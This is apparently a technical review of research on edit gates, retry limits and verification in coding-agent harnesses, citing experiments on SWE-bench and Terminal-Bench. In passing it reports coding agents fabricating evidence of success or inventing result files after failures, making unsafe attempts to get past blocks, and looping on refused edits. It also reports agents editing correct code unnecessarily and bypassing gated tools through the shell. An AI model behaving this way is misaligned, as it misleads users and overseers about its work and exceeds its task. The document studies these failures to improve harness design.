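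Comparisons of models within a single agent show the same pattern. *SWE-smith* (2025) ran SWE-agent with two models. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a small open model, produced a repetitive sequence of ten or more actions in over 25% of its runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in under 4%. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), which tests agents on larger software upgrades, GPT-5 rarely failed because of syntax or tool errors, whereas o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o more often looped or stopped too early. On one Django task in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors and failed, while Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same harness and almost the same number of actions, made one clean edit and succeeded.

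Stronger models still make errors and don't recover from all of them. *LH-Bench* (2026) recorded 590 errors across 96 runs in which agents turned web designs into code. Claude Code recovered from 71.1% of its errors, Codex from 74.0% and Gemini CLI from 63.6%. Most of the errors were failed tool calls, including timeouts, missing files and denied permissions.

Agents recovered from more than 85% of errors with structured, compiler-style messages, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signals about configuration. *LH-Bench* attributes this difference to the quality of the messages. However, configuration problems may also be harder to fix than a missing bracket, and the study did not test different messages for the same error.

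*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work in the terminal, found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs. But agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

These studies count many kinds of errors, and none separately reports recovery from refusals by a read gate or a freshness test. Some of these errors, such as service timeouts, may clear by themselves, but a refusal caused by a stale read never does, so repeating the call can't work.

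### 984 refusals in a week

Altimate Code, a coding agent for data engineering, provides the clearest record of agents ignoring a freshness test. According to a bug report from March 2026, the test rejected 984 calls in seven days, 943 to the edit tool and 41 to the write tool. The errors came in bursts that averaged 89.5 errors each, and the largest burst had 295.

The report attributed the refusal to a formatter, linter or other program that had changed the file after the agent read it. The refusal was correct, but the agent resubmitted the same edit without rereading the file. The harness updates its record only when the agent reads the file, so every retry was bound to fail, and the harness did not stop the agent from retrying.

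If all 984 errors belonged to bursts, there were only about 11 bursts. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often agents react badly to a freshness error. Many other agents may have reread the file after one refusal, and each would have added only one error to the count.

The developers later found that some refusals were mistaken. The harness had compared the file's modification time with the program's own clock, and in the logs, the two differed by a median of 651 milliseconds, more than the 50 milliseconds that OpenDev allows. They changed the harness to take its times from the file system, which prevents these false refusals. They also found 12 sessions stuck in loops, the worst with 782 retries, and an agent can still loop when the file has really changed.

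### When no retry can succeed

An agent can satisfy a read gate by reading the file, but when a hook permanently protects a file, the agent can't satisfy it and should stop and tell the user. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this by changing the environment of 102 repair tasks to create dead ends, for example by making the source folder read-only. These dead ends are similar to a permanent block by a hook, though the study didn't use edit gates. Each of eight models had up to 80 steps per task.

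With the six kinds of block that only outside help could remove, agents had seen enough to recognise the problem after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs used all 80 steps. Both GPT-5.6 models always stopped on their own after about ten or eleven more calls, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used all 80 steps in most of their runs. The agents could have ended each task earlier by submitting their work as unverified.

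Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, and the number of further calls fell to 17.5. The share of runs with unsafe attempts to get past the block fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

The tool also led some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent submitted an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. A gate's author can reduce this risk by stating in the refusal message whether the agent can meet the condition itself.

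An agent that can't finish a task may also claim to have finished it. *Failure as a Process* found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. Such a claim is easy to check when an edit was refused, because the harness has a record that it never changed the file.

### Naming the next step

A gate knows exactly which condition an edit failed, so its message can include the step that would meet it:

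| Reason for the refusal | Next step to name in the message |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the file | Read the whole file, then reconsider the edit |
| The file has changed since the last read | Read it again and check whether the edit still makes sense |
| The quoted text isn't in the file | Copy the text from the current version |
| The quoted text occurs more than once | Include more of the surrounding lines |
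| A hook protects the file | Stop and ask the user, because no retry will succeed |

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) measured how guidance on what to do after an error affects open models. They used errors with a known correct response. For example, if an edit fails because `old_string` is empty, the model should call the tool again with the missing text. When the error appeared only in the tool's result, as it does in most harnesses, five of the six models in the first experiment made the right correction in 2% to 80% of cases. Adding one sentence about what to do next clearly improved the results of five of the six.

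The position of the message also matters. After a failed call, Woo and colleagues repeated the error and the guidance in a new message in the user's role. They tested this at 30 points in real sessions with Qwen Code, a terminal agent, using three types of error at each. One model chose the correct next action in 55.6% of cases and another in 57.8%. Both scored 34.4 percentage points lower when the error appeared only in the tool's result, without guidance. Following the guidance counted as correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models understood the problem.

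Removing the failed call from the conversation is riskier. When Woo and colleagues removed it and added the guidance to the user's original request, Llama-3.1-8B no longer stopped after errors that it couldn't fix. Even with an explicit instruction not to call any more tools, it stopped in 0 of 60 cases, compared with 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call. The reason to consider removal is that models tend to copy what is already in their context. Woo and colleagues cite earlier research in which a record of a failed call raised very small models' chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%.

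In a small test with Qwen Code, a data service refused the agent access, and the agent could do nothing about it. With an added message, two Qwen3 models reported the problem in all 12 runs, after a single request. Without the message, the 8B model reported the problem in 67% of its runs and invented a result file in 33%, while the 32B model did each in 50%.

Wrong guidance could make matters worse. Woo and colleagues' software had to infer the type of error from its wording, and on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, it supplied the right guidance for only 29.8% of explicit errors. A program given the type of each error did 16.8 points better with smaller models and 18.5 points better with larger ones. An edit gate can also match its guidance to the type of error, as long as its author writes a separate message for each condition instead of one general error.

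The message must also be accurate about whether the file changed. In *Edit_file lies about status*, a Cursor user wrote in July 2025 that the edit tool often reported a failure even though it had saved the change. The agent then tried the same change again, found unexpected contents in the file, and failed again. A refusal should therefore state that the file is unchanged, and the harness should make sure this is true.

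### Returning the current text

The harness can save the agent a call by including the file's current text in the refusal. SWE-agent does something similar when it shows the original lines next to the rejected ones. Returning all of an unread four-line file such as `config.yaml` adds little to the context. With a 2,000-line file, each refusal would add another full copy, and an agent that kept repeating its edit would soon fill the context.

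After a stale read, the harness can give a shorter response by returning only the lines that have changed, but this requires both the old and new text. Fan and colleagues' harness stores only a hash, so it can detect a change but can't show what changed.

The Altimate Code report proposed that the agent should automatically reread the file after a freshness error. A harness can do this safely by reading the file itself, giving the model the new text and waiting for a new edit. Automatically retrying the old edit after the reread would defeat the gate. In the earlier `invoice.py` example, it would apply the edit that still assumed cents, which the freshness test had just blocked.

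If the refusal includes the whole file, the harness can record a full read and accept the next edit. If the refusal includes only an excerpt, a strict gate should still require the agent to read the rest.

### Retry limits and stuck detection

Better messages don't help a model that ignores them, so some harnesses also limit repetition. Fan and colleagues' system prompt includes the rule that after an error the model should correct its input instead of retrying the same call. Their harness also looks for streaks, meaning consecutive calls to the same tool with arguments that match byte for byte:

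1. After five identical calls, it adds a reminder to the conversation, once per streak. If the calls keep failing, the reminder is to read the error and try something different. If they succeed, it is that the model already has the result and should move on.
2. After eight identical failing calls, it ends the run.

A limit of eight identical calls per burst would have reduced the 984 errors in Altimate Code to about 88, assuming 11 bursts. The bug report suggested a lower limit of three attempts before the agent gives up or asks the user.

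Byte-for-byte matching makes false alarms unlikely, but it misses many loops. A model that guesses a slightly different `old_text` each time starts a new streak with every call. An agent can also alternate between two calls. With a 3,000-line file, for example, it might alternate between a default read, which counts only as partial, and an edit, which the gate refuses.

No two consecutive calls are the same, so they don't count as a streak under Fan and colleagues' definition. The agent could continue until it reached the 300-step limit. A harness could catch this by counting refusals for each file and reason, and resetting the count when an edit succeeds. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) similarly searches logs for several failed edits in a row to the same file, whatever their arguments.

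Fan and colleagues don't count denied permissions as failures, so their harness doesn't end the run after eight calls when an agent repeats a forbidden edit, though it still sends a reminder after five. They used the same stuck detection in every setting, so its effect on the results is unknown. Woo and colleagues also found no controlled evaluation of comparable features in other agent software, such as a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times.

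Reminders don't always work. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects misbehaving coding agents and sends them corrections. Of the successful recoveries, 39% involved getting out of an infinite loop and 17% involved supplying the right arguments for a tool. When agents didn't recover, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they disregarded the correction.

When an agent reaches its retry limit, the harness can end the run or ask the user for help. Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks the user to step in after repeated tool failures, according to its release notes, *Editor Performance Improvements and Bug Fixes*. This suits interactive work, since the user may know which program keeps changing the file. In an unattended run nobody can answer, so the harness has to stop and report which edits it refused.

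## Does enforcing a check work better than reporting it?

A fair comparison of enforced and advisory checks must give the model the same information in both cases and change only whether the check can block the next action. Most experiments don't do this, including the test of SWE-agent's linter, which removed the error messages along with the refusals.

*EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares enforcing checks with reporting their results as advice. Its system, EviACT, repairs bugs in a fixed sequence of stages, with checks between them. It resolved 81.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite when the checks were enforced and 72.7% when the same checks were only advice.

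### How EviACT's gates work

EviACT sets up the project, then locates the bug, writes a patch and verifies it. A language model finds the bug and writes the patch, but the harness controls when the next stage can begin.

During setup, EviACT runs tests that should fail because of the bug and keeps the failure log. For SWE-bench tasks, a model writes these target tests from the issue text. EviACT also divides the source code into spans, such as classes and functions, and records which spans call, import, contain or inherit from each other.

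Three gates then control the repair:

1. **Retrieval.** EviACT matches names and line numbers in the failure log against the spans, follows the connections to related code, and ranks the results. The top three spans form the suspect set, and the model must patch within it, although it can read nearby code.
2. **Compile gate.** A patch goes on to the tests only if it is a well-formed diff, applies cleanly, and passes a syntax check or build.
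3. **Test gate.** The target tests must pass before EviACT runs the project's full test suite, and the full suite must pass before it accepts the patch.

The formula for the compile gate is:

```
g(p) = I_diff(p) × I_apply(p) × I_comp(s0 ⊕ p)
```

`p` is the patch, `s0` is a clean copy of the faulty project, and `s0 ⊕ p` is that copy after the patch is applied. Each factor is 1 if the patch passes that check and 0 if it fails, so the product is 1 only if the patch passes every check. A patch whose context lines don't match the file scores 1 × 0 and isn't checked further. A patch that applies but leaves out a bracket scores 1 × 1 × 0. In both cases the model receives the diagnostics and tries again.

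If patches for the same suspect set keep failing the target tests, EviACT goes back to locating the bug. This happened in about 15% of the Lite tasks. EviACT then resolved 24% of those, which added about 3.6 points to its resolve rate.

Meng and colleagues describe every gate as a triple (e, c, a). The evidence e comes from an earlier stage, the check c(e) tests it, and the constraint a limits what the next stage may do. If the check fails, the next stage doesn't start, and the result goes back as feedback. An advisory check has evidence and a check but no constraint. A read gate fits the same scheme. Its evidence is the read record, its check compares the recorded hash with the file, and its constraint limits the edit tool to files that pass.

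In one of their case studies, setting a date format in Jackson, a Java library for JSON, also changed the time zone, so a test that expected Los Angeles time got GMT. Without gates, the model searched the log for the word "Exception", chose an unrelated file, `MappingIterator.java`, and made 19 failed attempts to patch it before its budget ran out. With gates, EviACT started from the method that sets the date format, reached `BaseSettings.java`, and fixed the bug with one patch. A compile gate alone could not have redirected the first run, since a patch to the wrong file can still compile.

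### What enforcement added

Meng and colleagues tested six versions of EviACT on all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Each version ran three times, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a limit of 45 minutes and 56 tool calls per task.

| Version | Mean resolve rate |
|---|---|
| No gates | 68.3% |
| Retrieval only | 70.3% |
| Compile gate only | 75.5% |
| Test gate only | 75.2% |
| All three checks as advice | 72.7% |
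| All three checks enforced | 81.0% |

The advisory version ran every check and showed the model the results but never blocked a stage. Enforcement resolved about 25 more tasks than advice, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 11.1). If a task counts as resolved when at least two of its three runs succeeded, 42 tasks were resolved only with enforcement and 11 only with advice. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.00002), so this is much stronger evidence than the nine-task difference in SWE-agent's linter experiment.

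Advice still added 4.4 points to the version without gates, so roughly a third of the total gain came from information and two thirds from enforcement. Enforcing the compile gate alone scored 2.8 points higher than giving all three results as advice. That difference is only about two standard errors, but it suggests that a model can have a correct diagnosis in its context and still not act on it.

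The average task also cost less with enforced checks ($0.010) than with advisory ones ($0.034). Compared with the version without gates, the enforced version made fewer tool calls (26.3 instead of 39.3 per task) and produced fewer patches that compiled but failed the tests (0.32 instead of 8.80). Although the gates add checks, they stop the model from spending its budget on patches that can't succeed.

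The gains from each gate alone add up to 16.0 points, more than the 12.7 points from all three together, so the gates must prevent some of the same failures. But they reinforce each other in locating bugs. The top three files included one that the real fix changed in 46.0% of tasks without gates, 71.0% with retrieval alone and 94.6% with all three. Retrieval alone had no failure log to start from, because the test gate produces it.

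EviACT's compile gate eliminated the errors it was built to catch. Meng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs from four benchmarks, and none ended with a malformed patch or one that didn't compile. In 45% of the runs, EviACT didn't find the right code. In 39%, it found the right code but changed it incorrectly, and in 13.5% the patch passed the target tests but failed the full suite. The rest ran out of time or tool calls. Of 100 accepted patches, 12 passed every test but were not general fixes.

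### How far this applies to edit gates

The advisory version removed all the constraints at once, so the 8.3-point difference does not isolate the effect of the compile gate, the part of EviACT most like a syntax gate. If the advisory version lacked the forced return to locating the bug, that step could account for up to 3.6 of the 8.3 points.

EviACT's gates also sit between the stages of a fixed workflow. The model submits a complete candidate patch, which EviACT tries on a clean copy of the project. An agent with an edit tool makes its change in many small steps, and some correct steps fail a check, such as adding the call to `json.loads` before the import. A complete patch would contain both changes, so EviACT rarely has to refuse unfinished work. Enforcement could therefore hinder an agent more in an ordinary loop than in this experiment.

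It is also unclear whether EviACT could retry after failing SWE-bench's own tests, which agents normally never see. EviACT accepts a patch only after the full test suite passes, and Meng and colleagues state that final validation follows the benchmark's official procedure. If it could retry, its scores would be too high, and the comparison would favour enforcement because only the advisory version could stop at a patch that fails those tests.

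The comparison covers one model and one benchmark. SWE-bench Lite contains only bugs whose fix is in a single file, which suits a suspect set of three spans. Stronger models also produce fewer patches that a compile gate would reject. The gate rejected 2.66 patches per task from GPT-4o but only 0.8 from Claude Opus 5.5. No independent team appears to have replicated the result.

### Asking for the same habits in a prompt

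EviACT's test gate makes the harness run a failing test before the model writes a patch. An alternative is to prompt the model to do this itself. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tried this instruction and one other with mini-SWE-agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task.

The agent received both instructions before its first edit. One was to state its understanding of the bug and its plan for fixing it, and the other was to write and run a minimal failing test.

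| Model and instruction | Resolve rate | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no added instruction | 44.4% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5, explain the bug first | 46.0% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5, write a failing test first | 44.0% | 17.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, no added instruction | 65.2% | 53.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, explain the bug first | 64.8% | 50.3 |

Each row covers 250 runs, so GPT-5's gain of 1.6 points is four runs, and the other two changes are one run each. The test instruction did make GPT-5's runs much longer. Its effect also varied by project, with gains of four to six points on astropy, django and matplotlib and losses of ten on scikit-learn and eight on sympy. Each project had only 50 runs, so even the largest of these changes is five runs.

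Mehta attributes the losses to test-writing using up the budget on hard tasks. That seems doubtful, because the average run took 17 steps and the limit was 250. More likely, a model that has misread the issue writes a test for the wrong behaviour, and its patch then passes that test.

EviACT's target tests have the same weakness on SWE-bench, since a model writes them too, yet the test gate alone raised its resolve rate by 6.8 points. EviACT's harness ran the tests and withheld patches that failed them, whereas in Mehta's experiment GPT-5 could write a poor test, ignore the result, or submit anyway. Enforcement may explain the difference in results, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and harnesses.

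*Confident and Wrong* concludes that a whole class of prompts given before the first edit fails to help, which is a lot to infer from two instructions. Prompts can help with some models, as the next experiment shows, but they are a weak substitute for a check where a rule must always hold. In an ablation with enterprise agents, *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) found that rules in the prompt alone let through violations that a check in code had blocked.

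### Refusing to let the agent finish

A harness can also press an agent to check its work at the end of a task. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting an agent's work checked, using seven models on subsets of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In these runs, the agent followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of its editing turns with a recognisable check before it edited again or stopped.

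Some designs only gave the agent instructions or reminders. Others stepped in when it tried to finish, either asking it to run checks or rejecting the completion and telling it to keep working. In a further group, a second model reviewed the work in a fresh context and returned its findings to the agent. The table shows average changes in resolve rate, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
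|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| System reminder after each edit | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Automated request to run checks before finishing | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Automated rejection of the completion | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Review by a second model (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Rejecting the completion worked better than asking for checks, particularly on SWE-bench. All three versions of the rejection that Zhang and colleagues tried raised the SWE-bench average by at least four points. They also cost about one and a half times the normal amount on SWE-bench and up to 1.76 times on Terminal-Bench.

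These gates are less precise than an edit gate, which rejects an edit for a specific fault and can report that fault. They leave the checking to the agent, so a rejection forces another round of work without establishing that anything is wrong.

The second model's reviews were only advice, but they worked about as well as rejection on SWE-bench and better on Terminal-Bench, for at most 1.25 times the normal cost. The second model could run its own checks but not change the code, and the agent used the findings to revise its work. The reviews gave the agent new information, whereas a rejection mostly pressured it to revise. EviACT's result is consistent with this because both of its versions had the same information. Together, the two experiments suggest that a harness should get a good diagnosis before considering whether to enforce it.

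The effects differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The system-prompt instruction raised MiniMax-M2.5's SWE-bench score by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen3.8-Max's by 2.3. These changes are multiples of about 1.15 points, which implies only 29 SWE-bench tasks with three runs each, so the result for any one model is uncertain. Extra checking can also cause failures. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.7-Max was following the instruction to verify its work when it deleted a repository to prepare another test. This removed the deployment hook it had installed there, and it failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

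### Gated file tools against a bare shell

Fan and colleagues' shell-only experiment, which covers four models and two benchmarks, looks like a test of edit gates. The table gives the resolve rates with the full tools, then with the shell alone.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
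| Nemotron-3-550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

On SWE-bench, the changes for the smallest Nemotron, the largest Nemotron and Mistral are statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, only the smallest model's drop is.

The gates can't explain the large drops, because most of the additional failures happened before an edit. Nemotron-3-30B kept calling file tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and its average run fell from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench, the share of its runs that ended without an edit rose from 27.8% to 75.4%. Among Mistral's unresolved SWE-bench runs, the share that never found the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%.

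Removing the tools changed several other things at once:

| | Full tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before editing | Instruction and enforced check | Instruction only |
| Changes since the last read | Enforced check | No check |
| Python errors after an edit | Automatic report | No report |
| Confirming that an edit worked | The tool returns a diff | An instruction to read the file back |
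| Searching and listing files | Separate tools | Shell commands |

The last two rows could help explain why Nemotron-3-550B improved. Its prompt now included advice to read each file back after changing it, since nothing else would validate the edit. It could also search, edit and test in a single command. It made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench, and its cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. It returned less often to files it had already changed, and the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. Any of these changes could have outweighed a loss from removing the gates.

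Nemotron-3-550B did well without edit gates, but gates have little to protect in these benchmarks. No user or formatter changes the files while the agent works, so checking whether a file has changed since the agent read it would catch almost nothing except the agent's own shell edits. The benchmarks' tests can also miss content lost when the agent overwrites a file it hasn't read.

### An experiment that would isolate the read gate

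The test outlined earlier, with and without the refusal, would need a third version to separate the effect of the refusal from that of the message:

| Version | What happens to the file | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | Stays as it was | "Edit not applied. You have not read this file." |
| Advisory | Changes | "Edit applied. You have not read this file." |
| Absent | Changes | "Edit applied." |

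Fan and colleagues' tool descriptions include a warning that the harness rejects edits to unread files. That would be false in two of the versions, so the experiment would need neutral wording. Running every version with and without a prompt instruction to read files before editing them would also show whether the gate adds anything for a model that already has the instruction.

The agent should keep its shell, because real agents have one and may use it to edit files after a refusal. The harness can detect these edits by hashing the project's files before and after each command. It should also log all the text it sends to the model, because an edit to `config.yaml` after `cat config.yaml` isn't blind, even if the read record doesn't list the file.

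The test should include both ordinary benchmark tasks and tasks with traps for a model that guesses, such as a configuration file with two timeouts or a `package.json` with unusual settings that the agent must preserve. Each task with a trap needs one check for whether the agent completed the request and another for lost or wrongly changed content.

Detecting a gate's effect from resolve rates alone would take thousands of tasks. If 5% of runs contain a blind edit and the gate turns a third of those runs from failures into successes, the resolve rate rises by 1.7 points. If one version succeeds where the other fails on 18% of tasks, as in EviACT's comparison, an experiment needs about 5,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, ten times as many as the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

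A more efficient design would save the agent's state at its first blind edit and continue from that point once under each of the three versions. The continuations would share the same history, and every comparison would involve an edit that the gate acts on. If the gate rescued a third of these cases and the outcomes of two versions differed in half of them, about 33 blind edits would be enough. If 5% of runs included a blind edit, collecting that many would take roughly 660 initial runs.

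An agent that is refused an edit early in a session may read more carefully before later edits, and branching would miss this effect. A smaller set of complete runs could measure it by counting how many unread files each agent tries to edit, which requires far fewer tasks than comparing resolve rates.

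## Errors that pass every check

An edit can satisfy every gate and still be wrong. Suppose a user reports that customers are paying for shipping on orders of exactly 50 euros. The agent reads the file with this function:

```python
def shipping(total):
    """Orders of 50 euros or more ship free."""
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.95
```

The agent replaces `total > 50` with `total > 49`. It has read the whole file, which hasn't changed since. The text it replaces occurs only once, the new line is valid Python, and a linter and a type checker report no errors. The shop's tests also pass if they only try orders of 49 and 50 euros. But an order of 49.50 euros now ships free. The comparison should have been `total >= 50`, as the line above it shows.

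Errors can pass for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Why the error passes | Example | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the file or the request | It takes a timeout in milliseconds for one in seconds | A test of the behaviour the user wanted, or a reviewer |
| The agent reads and edits the wrong file | It changes `dist/app.js`, which the next build overwrites | A hook that protects generated files |
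| The code is valid but does the wrong thing | `total > 49` instead of `total >= 50` | A test with an order of 49.50 |
| No change was needed | It "fixes" a bug that a colleague fixed last week | An attempt to reproduce the bug before editing |
| The edit bypasses the gated tool | A shell command rewrites 30 files | A comparison of the files before and after the command |

A run can belong in more than one row, because misunderstanding a request can lead an agent to edit the wrong file.

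### Valid edits with the wrong effect

Wrong code was already a bigger problem than broken edits in 2024. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify unresolved SWE-agent runs by cause of failure. It attributed 52.0% to implementations that were wrong or too specific (handling the case in the issue but not the general one) and 23.4% to series of failed edits. SWE-agent's syntax gate could not detect a syntactically valid edit that had the wrong effect. With EviACT's gates, too, most of the remaining failures came from failing to find the right code or changing it incorrectly.

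Repeating a run may not expose such an error. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks and counted the tasks on which a model submitted a patch in all five runs but never solved the problem. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure, because a monitor that records only whether the agent submitted a patch would show five successes.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs resolved | Silent failures, of 50 tasks |
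|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so every task it never solved counts as a silent failure. Gemini solved slightly more tasks, but it often ran out of steps without submitting anything, so the user at least knew that something had gone wrong.

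GPT-5's wrong patches for the same silently failed task were similar, with an average text overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to different tasks. That is a weak baseline, because patches to different code have little reason to overlap. But Mehta also found these patches more alike than those from unsolved tasks on which a model submitted a patch only some of the time. Agreement between several runs would therefore often mislead a user who took it as a sign of correctness.

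One such task concerned astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user adds a certain kind of array to a table, astropy silently converts it to another type, and the correct fix was to delete the four lines that do this. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. It spent 30 to 50 steps on each run and failed all five times. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps, also in all five runs. Libraries often announce a change before making it, but this task required the change itself. Rereading the file would hardly have helped, because both models had misunderstood what the user wanted.

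Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. Mehta regards them as traps in which the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the fix. Some may simply be hard, or have tests that accept only one of several reasonable fixes. On another 16 tasks, only one model failed silently, so a different model might have caught the error in review. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first reduced its silent failures only from 19 tasks to 16.

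Mehta's agent, mini-SWE-agent, has no edit gates, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these patches a gate would have refused. But a well-formed warning in a file the agent had read would pass both a read gate and a syntax gate.

### Changes to code that was already correct

Sometimes the code needs no edit. A bug report can stay open after someone has fixed the bug, and several users may report the same bug. An agent that works through bug reports automatically needs to notice when the bug has already been fixed.

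Mehta tested this on ten tasks by applying the correct fix before the agent started, but still giving it the original bug report. With five runs per task, every model changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. Only GPT-5 often submitted an empty patch, which it did in 40% of its runs.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built a larger test called FixedBench from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the fix already committed. An agent passes if it leaves the executable code unchanged, though it may edit comments, documentation and tests. Five models, mostly run in their makers' own harnesses, made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

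The two experiments use different definitions of an unnecessary change, which probably explains part of the gap. Mehta counted any non-empty patch, including one that only added a test. In FixedBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69.2% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, and Mehta would have counted those runs as errors.

Sonnet 4.6 changed the code unnecessarily in 35% of the tasks, even though it ran in Claude Code 2.1.81, where the edit tool still refused every edit to an unread file. A read gate doesn't prevent such changes, because an agent can read a correct function in full and change it anyway.

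The wording of the request made a large difference. Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts, and the table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| An instruction to edit the code, then the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| The report, then "reproduce the issue, then fix it" | 65.5% | 47.5% |
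| The same, but "if the issue is gone, report that and change nothing" | 80.5% | 88.5% |

(The prompts are paraphrased.)

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not reliably prevent unnecessary edits. With the third prompt, Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of its runs, almost as often as with the fourth (81.0%). But it left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of its runs it edited the code despite recognising that the bug was fixed. The fourth prompt worked better, apparently because it made "no change" an acceptable result. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's labels of the agents' behaviour. On a sample of 50 runs, 80.5% of its labels matched those of human annotators, and it assigned 75.0% of the labels that they did.

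According to the same labels, 87.1% of Sonnet's runs with unnecessary edits fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one. In 47.1%, an edit had no effect on what the code did, although GPT-5.4 used this label more freely than the human annotators. Some of the other changes may have been harmless or even useful, but the project's developers still have to review them.

More reasoning didn't clearly help. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct inaction rose from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 65.8% at extra high. But the model scored only 60.5% at extra high in the main experiment, so two runs at the same setting differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point difference between low and extra high.

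Evidence from the project helped. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the Git history and left the agent to install the software itself, the share of runs in which an agent given only the bug report correctly left the code unchanged fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. When they instead added a passing test for the fixed bug, the share rose to 72.7% and 70.0%. Even then, agents changed code that the test showed was working in more than a quarter of runs.

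#### Incomplete fixes

An agent that is more willing to stop may also stop too early. In 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch by GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, instead of the correct one. The bug was still there, so the agent should have changed the code.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no change | GPT-5.4 mini wrongly made no change |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 70.7% | 77.3% |
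| Reproduce, then fix or leave alone | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Given only the bug report, both models left faulty code unchanged more often than they had left correct code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues interpret their main finding as a sign that agents are simply too eager to act. This result doesn't fit that explanation, although the two sets of tasks differ. The models seem to have had trouble telling a working fix from a failed one. An agent may conclude from a plausible patch that the work is done, just as it may conclude from a bug report that work remains.

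A harness could enforce the reproduction step by refusing edits to the source code until a new test has failed. On a FixedBench task, an accurate test would pass immediately, so the harness would keep refusing edits. On a task with a faulty patch, the test would fail and the agent could proceed. This only works if the test is accurate, though. An agent that prefers to fix a similar problem can write a failing test for that problem, and the harness will then allow edits.

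### Edits that bypass the tool

A gate inside the edit tool covers only edits made with that tool. In Fan and colleagues' harness, a change made through the shell skips the read and freshness checks and triggers no linter report, so a mistake that the harness would normally report can go unnoticed.

Suppose an agent wants to rename the variable `rate` to `discount_rate` throughout a project and runs this command:

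```sh
grep -rl rate src | xargs sed -i 's/rate/discount_rate/g'
```

The command replaces every occurrence of the letters "rate" in the files under `src` with `discount_rate`, so Python's built-in `enumerate` becomes `enumediscount_rate`, which doesn't exist. If the agent had made this change with `edit_file`, the harness would have run `ruff` or `pyflakes` and reported the undefined name. The shell command returns no output to the model, and it may have changed files the model never opened.

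It is unclear how much of an agent's editing happens this way. Mistral-Medium-3.5 sent 40.4% of its workspace actions through the shell on SWE-bench Verified and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench. It also made 31.4 calls per task to the predefined tools on SWE-bench and 13.1 on Terminal-Bench. If those calls make up the rest of its workspace actions, the model ran about 21 shell commands per SWE-bench task and 34 per Terminal-Bench task. Fan and colleagues don't report how many of these commands changed a file.

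Benchmarks differ in how much of the agent's work a gate on the edit tool covers. The share is smaller on Terminal-Bench, where tasks involve a lot of work on the command line. To find out how well a gate covers a particular project, a developer would have to measure it there, for example by comparing the files that changed during a session with those listed as changed in the edit tool's output.

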